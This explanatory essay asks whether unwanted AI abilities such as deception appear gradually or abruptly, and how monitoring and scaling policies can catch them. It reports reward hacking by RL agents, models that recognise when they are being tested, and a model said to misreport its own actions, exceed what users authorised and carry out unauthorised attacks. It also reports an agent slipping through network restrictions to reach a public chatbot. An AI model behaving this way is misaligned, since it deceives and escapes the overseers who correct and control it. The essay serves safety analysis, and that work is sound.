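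Other models pass tests by using a narrow trick. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to play an old Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. They rewarded the agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents got a high reward by using a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. Someone who saw only the reward would have thought these agents played very well. Looking at the points the game gives for passing checkpoints would have exposed the trick, because a plane that doesn't move never reaches one.

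### Would we see deception coming?

Andrew Ng, who popularised the comparison with electricity, thinks we will have plenty of warning before AI develops unwanted abilities. He argued this in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter he wrote the year after the mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. He described a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter hid in the closet and told her little brother to say she was in the bathroom. Ng could hear her whispering and giggling, and the boy's acting was terrible. He concluded that deception, like most abilities, develops slowly, and that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, "we will see it coming from far away".

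Ng relies mainly on the mirage paper's argument, comparing a ten-digit answer marked all-or-nothing to a combination lock. He adds that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public but followed years of gradual progress. He is confident that developers will spot problems in time as long as they keep monitoring their models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave).

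The condition about monitoring matters a great deal. With the combination lock, only someone who counts correct digits will notice the early progress, and it isn't obvious what to count when testing for deception. Gradual progress can also be quick, so a model that improves steadily over two months may leave little time to build a safeguard.

The hide-and-seek story has another weakness. Ng noticed his children's plan because they tried it before they were any good at it. A model might become good at misleading people through harmless training, such as writing fiction or playing bluffing games, before it has any reason to deceive its developer. Its first attempt might then be competent. Ng's argument is about ability, so it is little help in predicting when a model will start to use that ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats the two separately, and lists as another limitation that both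 relevant capabilities and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in some way, might change suddenly with scale.

Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that studies of harm in small models might not reflect what happens in larger ones. As an example of something few developers would think to monitor, they used a dataset of more than 7,000 defendants from a Florida county and asked language models to predict who would commit another crime. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it to illustrate how harmful abilities can develop unnoticed as models grow.

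### When a larger agent changes its strategy

The strongest evidence against Ng comes from the agents that Pan and colleagues trained. In reinforcement learning, developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something similar that is easier to measure. Pan's team set up nine flawed proxies across four simulations: the Atari game, road traffic, a city's response to COVID and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. They trained agents on the proxies and separately recorded the true reward, which measured what they wanted.

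For each of nine proxy rewards, the researchers varied the agents' parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at some size.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded it for a high average speed. Smaller agents merged into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

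An invented example shows why this earned more reward. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stays put, the other nine travel at 25 and the average across all ten is 22.5, even though the tenth car never reaches its destination.

The agents' driving skill may have improved steadily here. A small improvement can make a different strategy work better than the current one, and an agent's behaviour then changes completely. This resembles the case where a network has two methods for the same task and one overtakes the other.

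A developer who tracked only the average speed would have seen only improvement. Pan's team found that the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so even a check that the two generally agreed might have given false reassurance. The drop in the true reward was easy to see once it had happened, but the smaller agents' results gave little warning of it.

These agents were small networks trained for a single task, so the experiment shows that abrupt changes in unwanted behaviour are possible, not that they are common in language models. Some of the behaviour was only mildly bad. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and did well on health and the economy. It lost true reward because early restrictions are politically unpopular, and the proxy reward left out political popularity.

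Since Pan's team couldn't rely on trends, they proposed comparing each new agent with an older one that people already trust and raising an alarm if the new one behaves very differently. This makes the older agent useful even if nobody can extrapolate from its results.

### Do larger models recognise tests better?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, we can learn little from its test results about how it behaves in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) concluded that this recognition grows steadily with size. They used the same kind of probe on models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that the probe's results improved with size along a power law.

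Most model families in their analysis had only one or two sizes, so much of the trend came from comparing different companies' models. They also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, partly because other researchers had suspected that those models had seen test questions. Their appendix shows that recognition didn't increase with size in the Qwen family.

Manek tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Google's Gemma 2:

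| Model | Best probe result | Where in the network (percent of depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30 |

With 400 prompts, each result has a typical random error of between 0.02 and 0.03. The drop from the 3-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is too large for random error to explain, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance. In Gemma 2, the signal weakened with each increase in model size. These results don't provide a general law that a developer could use to forecast the next model.

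The last column matters more for anyone who wants to monitor models' internals. A developer who built a probe for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would have put it near the end of the network, but in the 14-billion-parameter model the clearest signal is near the beginning. The developer would have to redesign the probe for the larger model, and might not notice that the old one had stopped working well.

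Neither study shows that models deceive anyone. Chaudhary and colleagues say their trend makes it possible to forecast "deceptive behavior", but they measured only whether a model's internal numbers differ between tests and ordinary use. A model could recognise every test and still behave no differently. The models tested are also much smaller than today's leading ones. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he expects its next models to recognise tests even more often.

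### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

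This supports Ng in one important respect. OpenAI was monitoring its models, found the problem and acted before the public could use the model. But it found the problem in a model it had already built and intended to release within weeks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate why the behaviour had got worse. The news reports give no rates for the two models, so we can't tell how large the change was.

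The unwanted behaviour may have come with an improvement. The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits. A benchmark that rewards finished tasks would count the persistence as progress, much as average speed did in the traffic simulation.

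There had been a visible trend in a related behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software that the target relies on. It found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. TNW reported that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and Sol in 6.3 percent. Sol's rate is a clear warning if somebody runs the test on the earlier model and takes the result seriously, but it wouldn't have been enough to predict that Astra's rate would be nearly five times as high.

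Some problems appear between tests, and a test scheduled for the end of training can come too late. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

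OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

### How far apart can two tests be?

Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 70 to 90 percent between two tests. If mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task rises from 2.8 to 35 percent.

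If the first test consists of 40 attempts, we should expect about one success, and there is a 32 percent chance of seeing none. We should expect 14 successes in the second test. A developer who recorded only completed tasks might think the ability had appeared suddenly, but testing the steps separately would have shown a 70 percent success rate in the first test.

The useful gap between tests depends on how quickly the steps improve. Suppose the loss on each step halves with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase will see this:

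| Compute compared with the first test | Chance of getting each step right | Whole task completed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 21 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 36 |

That gives the developer two tests in between to notice the rise. But GPT-3's loss on three-digit addition fell much faster, to about one eleventh as compute grew nearly fourteenfold. At that rate, the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 takes slightly less than a fourfold increase in compute, and the developer gets no test in between.

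The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, was released in 2023 and required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute quadruples in about nine months even if a developer's actual compute stays the same.

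Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 calls for a report on overall risk every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which describes the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic also said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable one. By August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

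Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, or 7 in the six months between Anthropic's reports. At that rate, the best model's score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-3 could rise from 10 percent to about 76 percent between two reports. If the reports were three months apart, it would reach about 37 percent. Anthropic can test its models more often than it publishes these reports, so the calculation shows only what outsiders might miss.

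In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger thresholds, because its models were approaching or crossing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the old version dated from 2023. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI then proposed that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Developers would therefore check safety whenever they decide whether to continue a run, instead of on a fixed schedule. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make the evidence as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

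### Limits based on compute or loss

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and reduce any serious risks. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models that used less compute.

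Compute has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to ability. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scores 13 points higher than Llama 3.1 on Epoch's index. A model of Gemma 4's size would cross the threshold only if its developer trained it on about 54 trillion tokens. Crossing the threshold is a sensible reason to look closely at a model, but it doesn't mark the point where dangerous abilities begin, and models below it aren't necessarily safe.

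OpenAI has suggested using the loss instead. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that, on the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent over the whole period.

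Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes successive thresholds, with other tests used alongside the loss. No one has fixed a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' figures aren't comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies use different test text and split it into tokens differently.

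A limit on loss would also miss anything developers add later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The progress between them came mostly from post-training and longer reasoning.

Pachocki concedes this, and he doesn't claim that the loss can be used to predict which abilities will come next. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that the recent abilities would appear at the losses where they did. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.
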